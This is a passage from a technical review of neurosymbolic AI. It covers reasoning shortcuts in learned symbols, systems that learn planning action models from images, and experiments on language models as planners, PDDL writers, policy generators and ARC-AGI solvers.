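A small example from the same review makes it possible to compare the remedies. A network reads single images of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the training data contain only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read the 4 as any digit a if it reads the 5 as 9 − a, which gives ten options. Similarly, there are six options for the 3 and the 2, so 60 readings fit. The table shows how many are left after each addition to the training signal:

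| Added to the two sums | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Different digits must get different symbols | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is greater than the second | 15 |
| Labels for the images of 4 | 6 |
| The product of the two digits | 4 |
| The product, and which digit is greater | 1 |
| Labels for the images of 4 and of 3 | 1 |
| The sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Labelling the symbols directly is the most reliable remedy, but it requires much of the labelling that learning from answers avoids. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of symbols, because a flexible network that looks at a whole scene can fit the labelled combinations and misclassify the rest. The number of combinations grows exponentially. Processing each object separately avoids this problem if a program can find the objects. Another method needs fewer labels. People label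 a handful of typical examples of each symbol, and the network classifies new inputs by their distance from these prototypes. This works as well as full labelling if the symbols form separate clusters in the network's vector space.

Training on several tasks requires answers for all of them, and the tasks must be chosen carefully. Neither sum nor product depends on the order of the digits, so a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both answers right. Four readings therefore remain in the table until the comparison is added, although Marconato and colleagues write that sum and product together leave only the correct one in this example. They consider generating suitable tasks automatically an open problem.

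Other remedies need no labels. Training can require the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols, or to give slightly altered copies of an image the same symbol and different images different symbols. Both methods discourage the network from merging digits, as in the second row of the table, but neither detects a consistent swap. Street scenes are also difficult to reconstruct. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead adds general background knowledge about the symbols to the training objective, as a preference rather than a strict rule. The review lists BDD-OIA results for four remedies, including labels and prototypes, and none eliminated every shortcut.

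### Making the network unsure where it should be

When no practical remedy is left, a system can at least indicate which symbols are unreliable. In the exclusive-or task, the data can't determine whether an image pair showing 1 and 0 should be read as (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a well-calibrated network would give each reading a probability of 0.5. Most neurosymbolic systems can't express this, because they assign each symbol its own probability and assume that the symbols are independent. If each symbol has a 0.5 probability of being 1, then (1, 1) and (0, 0) also get a probability of 0.25 each, and those readings have the wrong exclusive or. Training therefore pushes such a network towards full confidence in one reading.

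A method named bears trains an ensemble of networks and rewards them for finding different solutions. For the driving data, one network may label pedestrians as red lights and another may label red lights as pedestrians, while all of them label green lights the same way. Averaging their predictions gives uncertain symbols exactly where the rules allow more than one meaning. Ensembles of five to ten networks were enough in practice, but they take five to ten times as much computation to train as one network. NeSyDM gets a similar effect from a single diffusion model, which fills in the symbols step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones.

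Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, avoid the extra training by averaging one trained network's output over all the relabellings that leave every answer unchanged. For exclusive or, they average the network's reading with its swapped version, which gives each reading a probability of 0.5 and doesn't affect the answer. On digit tasks with known shortcuts, the averaged network's confidence matched its accuracy better than the ensemble's did. The method is exact only for shortcuts that are symmetries, so it would miss the merged digits in MNIST-Half.

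These methods don't correct any symbols, but they show people which ones are worth labeling. Marconato and colleagues report that removing shortcuts took fewer labels when they labeled the symbols with the highest uncertainty under bears than when they used an ordinary system's uncertainty.

### Learning the rules as well

So far the rules were given and correct. A system that also has to learn the rules can make new mistakes. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could map even digits to 0 and odd ones to 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. It would be right on all the training data but answer −1 instead of 1 for the missing combination. Marconato and colleagues note that labelling the symbols doesn't prevent this mistake, because a network can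 have the right symbols and still learn the wrong rule.

Some systems that learn to plan from images invent their own symbols, such as LatPlan, which Asai and Fukunaga presented in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2017), and Ajith and Chamzas's STRIPS-WM. Others use predicates that people supply, such as ROSAME (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2024) and NeSyAM, which Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues presented in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026).

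| System | What it observes | How an image becomes a state | Predicates | Lifted schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatPlan | Images before and after unnamed actions | A network encodes it as a string of bits | Invented | No |
| STRIPS-WM | The same, plus a number for each concrete action | A network gives it a code, and a solver assigns atoms to the code | Invented | No |
| ROSAME-I (ROSAME with images) | Images, actions with their objects, and all atoms true at the end | A network classifies each atom | Supplied | Yes |
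| NeSyAM | The same, but parts of the images may be hidden | A network classifies the first image, and later states follow from the actions | Supplied | Yes |

### Systems that invent their symbols

LatPlan trains its encoder together with a decoder that has to rebuild the image from the encoder's bits, which stops the encoder from discarding what is in the picture. The program then writes a planning domain over these bits. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) describes how a user supplies pictures of the start and the goal, an ordinary planner finds a plan, and the decoder turns the plan back into a series of pictures. Asai and Fukunaga demonstrated LatPlan on image versions of the 8-puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi and a game of switching lights on and off. Because the goal is a picture, nobody needs to know what any particular bit means. But each bit describes a picture of one particular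 puzzle, with no variable that could stand for an additional tile.

Ajith and Chamzas removed the decoder, reasoning that most details of an image don't affect what a robot can do. Their network compresses each image into a few numbers, rounds these to fixed levels, and learns to predict the code of the next image from the current code and the action. A network could make perfect predictions by giving every image the same code, so they also train theirs to infer each action from the codes before and after it.

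The solver, like DIAS, can't learn requirements from successful examples alone. It therefore treats an action as impossible in a situation if no recorded transition shows it there, and it allows exceptions but penalizes them. This assumption may be wrong, since the robot may never have tried the action. The solver needed nine exceptions in the simulated table-setting task, which had 70 actions, 12,000 transitions and 101 situations. It needed 13 for the real photographs.

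STRIPS-WM reached the goal every time with the real photographs and in a small blocks task. In the simulated table-setting task, its success rate fell on longer plans, even though the learned rules reproduced every recorded transition. This is the planning version of a reasoning shortcut, in which the symbols explain all the training data but the rules still allow transitions that can't happen. Ajith and Chamzas could detect it because they checked each plan against a hand-made graph of the true situations.

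They also connected the system to a simulated robot arm. The network identified the atoms with 100% accuracy on images of situations it knew, and with 99.7% accuracy when the researchers shifted the camera and added other disturbances. But if the arm dropped an object between two of the usual places, none of the 101 situations matched, the symbols became unreliable, and the system couldn't recover.

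### Systems that start from given predicates

ROSAME trains a small network for each action schema. For every predicate that could apply to the action's objects, the network outputs the probabilities of four roles: the action doesn't involve the atom (p_N), requires it and leaves it true (p_P), adds it (p_A), or requires and deletes it (p_D). All instances of an action share these probabilities, so the learned model is lifted. The image version, ROSAME-I, compares the atoms it reads from each image with those the schemas predict from the previous image. The complete list of atoms at the end of each sequence ties the symbols to their names. Xi and colleagues later built their system for sequences without action labels on ROSAME.

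ROSAME-I depends on a good reading of every image. If the robot's gripper is outside the picture, the image after a pick-up doesn't show what the robot is holding. Kikaj and colleagues therefore let NeSyAM read only the first image directly. It applies the recorded actions to get complete possible histories, then checks how well these match the later images and the final atoms. To reduce shortcuts, it also rules out histories in which an action adds an atom that is already true.

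They compared the systems on six domains, including Blocksworld, Logistics and the 8-puzzle, with 70 to 2,250 training sequences of five or ten actions. The domains have 191 possible combinations of an action and a predicate, and in 101 of them the action doesn't involve the predicate. The table gives the average number of roles that each system got right over three runs:

| Images | ROSAME-I: involved (of 90) | ROSAME-I: not involved (of 101) | NeSyAM: involved (of 90) | NeSyAM: not involved (of 101) |
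|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 28.3 |
| Random parts hidden | 61.3 | 46.3 | 88.3 | 36.3 |
| Parts relevant to the action hidden | 68.0 | 59.0 | 89.3 | 24.3 |

NeSyAM nearly always finds the true requirements and effects of actions, even when they aren't observed. In Blocksworld, it found all 18 as the number of blocks grew from five to eight, while ROSAME-I dropped from 18 to fewer than 8. NeSyAM's training time rose more, from 31 to 56 minutes, compared with 25 to 31 minutes for ROSAME-I.

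NeSyAM wrongly gives most of the predicates that aren't involved in an action a role in it. Kikaj and colleagues attribute this to a reasoning shortcut in the data. If every package in the training images is red, then `red(o)` is true before and after every pick-up, so the images can't show whether a package must be red to be picked up. A planner using a learned schema that requires `red(o)` would not pick up a blue package.

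That can't be the whole explanation. ROSAME-I breaks such ties in favour of a requirement, so it would also have misclassified any uninvolved atom that was always true. Yet on complete images it classified 96 of the 101 correctly, so most of these atoms must sometimes have been false when the action happened. NeSyAM's formulas probably keep it from using this evidence. In its model, a true atom stays true with probability (p_N + p_P)/(p_N + p_P + p_D), and a false atom becomes true with probability p_A/(p_A + p_N). If p_A and p_D are 0, the model predicts that true atoms stay true and false atoms stay false, whether p_P is 0.9 and p_N is 0.1 or the other way round. Training therefore can't distinguish between these two settings, whatever the images show. ROSAME-I has a separate loss that penalizes requiring a false atom. Kikaj and colleagues suggest adding a preference for "not involved".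 The comparison also counts roles rather than solved problems, and a single false requirement can block a plan.

### Invented and lifted at once

In these experiments, the learned lifted schemas were correct when people supplied the predicates, either the objects of each action or a solver to infer them, and a complete symbolic description of at least one moment in each sequence. With none of these inputs, STRIPS-WM found usable symbols for a fixed set of objects, given enough transitions to cover the situations it would meet.

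None of the four systems in the comparison uses images to invent predicates that also apply to new objects. Some of the parts for such a system exist. STRIPS-WM's graphs for the table-setting tasks have about 100 nodes, and the solvers of Bonet, Geffner and their colleagues have found lifted schemas from graphs of that size. But those solvers need many arrows to share a name, such as "pick", and STRIPS-WM gives every concrete action its own number, so picking up the same cup from two places counts as two unrelated actions.

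## Do large pretrained models make a formal target language unnecessary?

Unlike the learners in the previous sections, which started with a formal language and some data, a large language model has already been trained on much of what people have written, including planning textbooks, known strategies for stacking blocks and a lot of program code. If it can solve a planning problem when prompted, there may be little reason to learn schemas and rules at all.

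A formal language makes it possible to state a problem exactly, search for a solution with a planner, and confirm that solution with a checker. Pretrained models can now do much of the searching, but it is less clear that they remove the need for exact statements and checks. Most of the experiments that show the models' strength rely on both.

### Planning without a planner

A few years ago, several studies found that language models failed even at simple planning tasks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks.

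Each model received the domain and the instance in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard file format for planning problems written in STRIPS and its extensions. The prompt also contained worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and the program VAL checked every plan action by action. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

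Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA solved 204.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
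| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 234 | 245 | 231 |

A lead of 11 tasks is small when each model has only one attempt, so the pattern across domains is more informative. The model did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same few actions many times, and it solved about half as many Rovers tasks as the planner. OpenAI's models improved very quickly between generations, with GPT-3.5 solving no tasks, GPT-4.1 solving 20 and GPT-5 solving 205. The experiments predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they probably understate what current models can do.

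The last column comes from a test of whether the models use the formal structure or the words. The researchers replaced every name of an action, predicate or object with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, because the semantics of STRIPS ignores names, but it made a large difference to older models. GPT-4.1 dropped from 20 solved tasks to none, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks.

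Gemini might still have relied on memory, because its written reasoning often identified the domain despite the scrambled names. For example, it recognized Sokoban from the grid with things to push. It consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never the other four domains. But with scrambled names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains. If recognizing the domain had kept its score up, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognize.

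The models also produced several plans of more than 200 steps without a mistake, including one of 1,729 steps that GPT-5 found in Miconic. Plans that long require far fewer than one mistake per hundred steps. This is a big change from the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, in which a smaller model got worse as the grids grew.

The planners keep some advantages. They run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners are still decisively better at finding shortest plans. There is also no guarantee that a language model's plan is valid, or that the model will find a plan if one exists. Checking the plan with VAL solves the first problem, since a plan that passes is as valid as one from a planner.

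VAL can do so only because it has the schemas. In this experiment the model replaced the planner, but people still wrote the problem and the standard of success in the formal language.

### Letting the model write the formal description

Most people with a planning problem have a description in ordinary language rather than a PDDL file, which takes expertise to write. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the file and a planner to do the search.

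In their system, the model first turns the description into a structured summary and then into a PDDL domain and instance. A planner tries to solve the instance. The model reads the error messages and calls one of several helpers, each of which is the same model with a different prompt. One helper repairs syntax, another looks for constraints that the first version missed, and another has no fixed task and gets its instructions when it is called. After at most four rounds, the model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

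The researchers compared this with simply asking the model for a plan, using four sets of tasks from PlanBench, a benchmark for planning with language models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21 | 90 | 99 | 99 |
| Logistics | 49 | 100 | 97 | 98 |
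| Blocksworld with misleading names | 33 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7 | 100 | 98 | 97 |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but did not help Gemini 3 Flash, which had almost no room to improve. Two smaller or older models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gained 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 did surprisingly badly alone, averaging 28% against 77% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. The cause may be a setting, such as how much the model reasoned before answering, so GPT-5.4's gain may be a poor measure of its ability.

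The scores are also less exact than those of Corrêa and colleagues, because another language model judged whether each plan matched the reference answer. When it judged the same answers three times, the scores for GPT-5.4 without the planner varied by about 7 points on average. This variation is small compared with a gain of 50 points or more, but larger than any difference in the Gemini columns.

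Translation lowered the scores of two models on a harder test, Sokoban puzzles with corridors 90 to 100 cells long. With the planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5 rose from 34% to 40%. The stronger models gained little on scheduling tasks, such as finding a time when several people can meet, but these results are hard to interpret because some of the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous.

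The planner guarantees only that a plan is correct for the PDDL file. Suppose a model writes the Delivery domain and forgets that `drop` deletes `hold(o)`, the mistake from the first section. The file has no syntax errors, and VAL will accept plans for it. On the 4 by 4 grid, a planner can have the robot pick up package 1 in cell 3 and put it straight back down, which frees the hand but leaves `hold(package1)` true. The robot then fetches package 2, walks to cell 16 and applies `drop` to both packages. This plan takes 13 actions instead of 16, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will prefer it, even though package 1 never leaves cell 3. Nothing inside the formal system reveals the mistake, so someone has to compare the file with the world or run the plan and check the result.

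### Programs that act as general policies

A language model can also write a single strategy for all instances of a domain. The rule-based policies described earlier have the same aim, but they use rules over features instead of a program. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, gave models a domain in PDDL, two small problems, and a worked example from the Gripper domain, and asked for a Python program that picks an action in any state. They requested ten programs from each of three models, kept the one that did best on ten small problems, and did not use the language model after that.

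If the program proposes an action whose requirements don't hold, a wrapper replaces it with a random possible one. Any plan that reaches the goal is therefore valid. The researchers then ran the programs on 90 much larger problems per domain, with the same limits of time and memory for the planner LAMA:

| Domain | Solved by the Python policy | Solved by LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 61 |
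| Ferry | 90 | 68 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 |
| Satellite | 90 | 89 |
| Spanner | 90 | 30 |
| Transport | 90 | 66 |
| Rovers | 12 | 67 |
| Childsnack | 11 | 35 |
| Floortile | 0 | 11 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 40 |
| All | 563 | 557 |

The results are nearly all or nothing, because a program works at any size if it contains the right idea and is close to useless otherwise. Sokoban probably has no fast general strategy, since it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. But Chen and colleagues think that Childsnack, Floortile and Rovers do have tractable strategies, which the models didn't find. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and two early versions of Gemini Flash, and newer ones might do better.

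The researchers also had the models write programs that estimate the distance to the goal, and used these to guide a search. This solved fewer problems overall (397), but at least 30 in each of eight of the ten domains. The total rose to 630 when the researchers used results on the small problems to choose between the pure policy and a search that used both kinds of program. The graph neural network that chose among longer jumps solved 668 of 900 problems from the same competition, but it was trained separately for each domain, and the computing set-ups differed.

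Removing all meaningful names from the input improved the distance estimates in three domains and worsened them in two. Policies for Ferry, Miconic and Spanner still solved every problem, while those for Blocksworld and Satellite got much worse.

Python has fixed rules of meaning, so these policies are also symbolic representations, and people can read them. Python can express more than Geffner's rule language, which is so limited that a fast test can often certify that a policy will stop on every instance. No such test can exist for Python programs in general. Chen and colleagues found that their policies sometimes chose pointless actions at random and then undid them, and that some plans for Transport were about 100 times as long as LAMA's. McCarthy warned that expressiveness has such drawbacks. But rule learning produced no policy for Satellite within 12 hours, whereas a language model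 wrote one that solved all 90 problems.

### Pretrained models in place of trained perception

In systems such as DeepProbLog, a network learns to read images by training through a logical rule. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that this kind of training is mostly no longer needed. They propose asking a foundation model (a large model pretrained on general data) for the symbols, such as which digits are in the images, and passing its answers to an ordinary program that does the reasoning. They call this neuro-symbolic prompting.

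They compared it with two systems that train networks through a program, Scallop and ISED, on five tasks. Positive numbers in the table mean that training was more accurate:

| Task | Training minus prompting, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | +11 |
| Evaluate a handwritten formula | +25 |
| Name a plant from a photograph of its leaf | +31 |
| Answer questions about a scene of simple objects | −15 |
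| Work out a family relationship from a text | −39 |

Training won three of the five comparisons, which looks like poor support for the argument. Stein and colleagues give three reasons to discount it.

They call one the compute pitfall. Larger pretrained models did better on these tasks and came closer to the trained systems, so training a special network brings less and less benefit. The best models in the experiment were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

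The data pitfall is that a small network trained on one collection of images learns that collection's quirks. When the researchers added 3% random noise to the handwritten formulas, which people would barely notice, the trained system lost 21 points and the prompted one lost 6. In one digit sum, the last digit looks more like a 1 but is labeled 2. Gemini read it as a 1 and got the sum wrong, while Scallop read it as a 2, which the researchers attribute to memorization.

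The program pitfall is closely related to reasoning shortcuts. The leaf program is a decision tree over the leaf's edge, shape and texture, and some of these features are hardly visible in the photographs. Scallop produced whatever features led the tree to the right plant. The researchers asked people to look at the features of the leaves that Scallop named correctly and Gemini didn't. Their answers differed from Scallop's 59% of the time for the edge and 60% of the time for the shape. By the researchers' measure, only 16% of Scallop's extra correct answers on leaves rested on the right symbols. The figure was 14% for questions about scenes and zero for family relationships.

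This is a good argument if the symbols matter. A pretrained model learns what "smooth edge" means from a vast amount of text and pictures, not from the program, so a faulty program can't distort its output. But if someone only wants the name of the plant, the trained system is 31 points better. The prompted system does worse because the formal description doesn't fit the photographs, and the trained system compensates for the mismatch by applying the words incorrectly.

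Stein and colleagues anticipate the reply that training may still be necessary in specialized fields missing from the pretraining data. There they recommend adapting a pretrained model instead of starting from scratch. They also anticipate the reply that a small network may be the only option on a device with little computing power. They consider adaptation a reasonable compromise in many cases.

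They want to keep the symbolic part. When family puzzles needed more steps of reasoning, Gemini's accuracy fell behind if it reasoned in words, but stayed high if it only extracted the facts and a program did the rest. They see choosing the symbols and writing the program as unsolved, and people did both in all five tasks. In their example of ChatGPT writing its own program to answer a question about a scene, the code is wrong. Their proposal therefore replaces gradient training through rules, but it doesn't settle Geffner's starting question of where the predicates and rules come from.

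### What ARC-AGI-2 shows about cost and score

The visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 test this more directly, because each has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance. A task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the puzzles' annual contest, at least two people without any training solved each task.

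Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. To find short programs that reproduce the example pairs, it changes candidates at random and keeps the better ones. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as movement and counting guide the search. The preference for short programs is the same bias that Geffner recommends for learning schemas, and a person can read every program AlexNot finds.

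| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.3% | public | $0.000035 |
| Best entry in the 2025 contest | 24% | private | $0.20 |
| Solver by Johan Land, built on language models | 72.9% | semi-private | $38.99 |

Land's solver generates candidate answers through text, images and code, and a language model then compares the reasoning behind them. It solved more than five times the share of tasks that AlexNot did, at about a million times the cost per task. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the two systems were tested on different sets of tasks, one of which anyone can download.

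Since then, large models have come close to a perfect score. The *Results* scoreboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The price of a task depends on how much text the model produces while it reasons. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, one AlexNot task costs less than a single output token, and a puzzle that took 50,000 tokens would cost $2.

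AlexNot therefore shows that a purely symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles extremely cheaply, but its 13% is far below the scores of the strongest models. Case and Danger, who don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, combined AlexNot with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard.

We can't tell from a score of 95.8% whether a model writes programs on the way to its answers. Some systems do. Imbue (2026), an AI company, had language models improve a piece of code for each puzzle over many rounds, keeping the versions that worked best. This method scored 95% on the public tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it raised the score of a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, to 2.8 times what that model scored alone. AlexNot also searches for programs by variation and selection, but it makes random changes, whereas a pretrained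 model can suggest changes that are likely to help.

ARC-AGI-3, a later test in which the solver plays small video games without instructions and has to discover the rules, provides more evidence about how a model works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* analyses the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 62.7%, for about $26,000, when it could carry forward only its own notes. When the set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%, for about $19,000, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

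The model wrote its notes in its own compact code. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records an ordered series of changes to two mechanisms. Other entries record the player's position, what the player carries and what each control does. In a further test with access to a computer, the model wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

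Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A supporter of Sutton's Bitter Lesson could say the same, because nobody built the notation into the model. The case doesn't fully support either side, since the model describes an unfamiliar world with objects, relations and rules, much as Geffner recommends, but nobody had to choose a target language for it.

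However, the notes lack fixed semantics. "Retract10 to2" has meaning only because the model keeps using it consistently, and if two notes contradict each other, no rule determines what follows. A program that simulates the patrols does have fixed semantics, so the model can run it and discover that it's wrong. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. The games are also deterministic and have definite goals, as ARC Prize points out, so they resemble classical planning more than the open world.

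### Proofs that a computer checks

If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so no person has to read the proof to know whether the answer is right. AlphaProof, which Chiatti and colleagues count as neurosymbolic, writes its proofs in Lean, one such language.

Here the network guides the search, and the formal language determines what counts as a proof. A model that can produce fluent but false arguments is much more useful when a program rejects every false one.

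This resembles the division of labour that Geffner describes, but proving is an easier case for a formal language than learning is, because people designed Lean and wrote its library of definitions, and a prover starts from a given statement. The checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement, but people have to read the statement and the definitions it uses to judge whether it expresses what a mathematician had in mind.

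A learner that watches a delivery robot has to come up with such a statement itself, for example that `pick` requires an empty hand, and a proof checker can't determine whether that is true of the robot.
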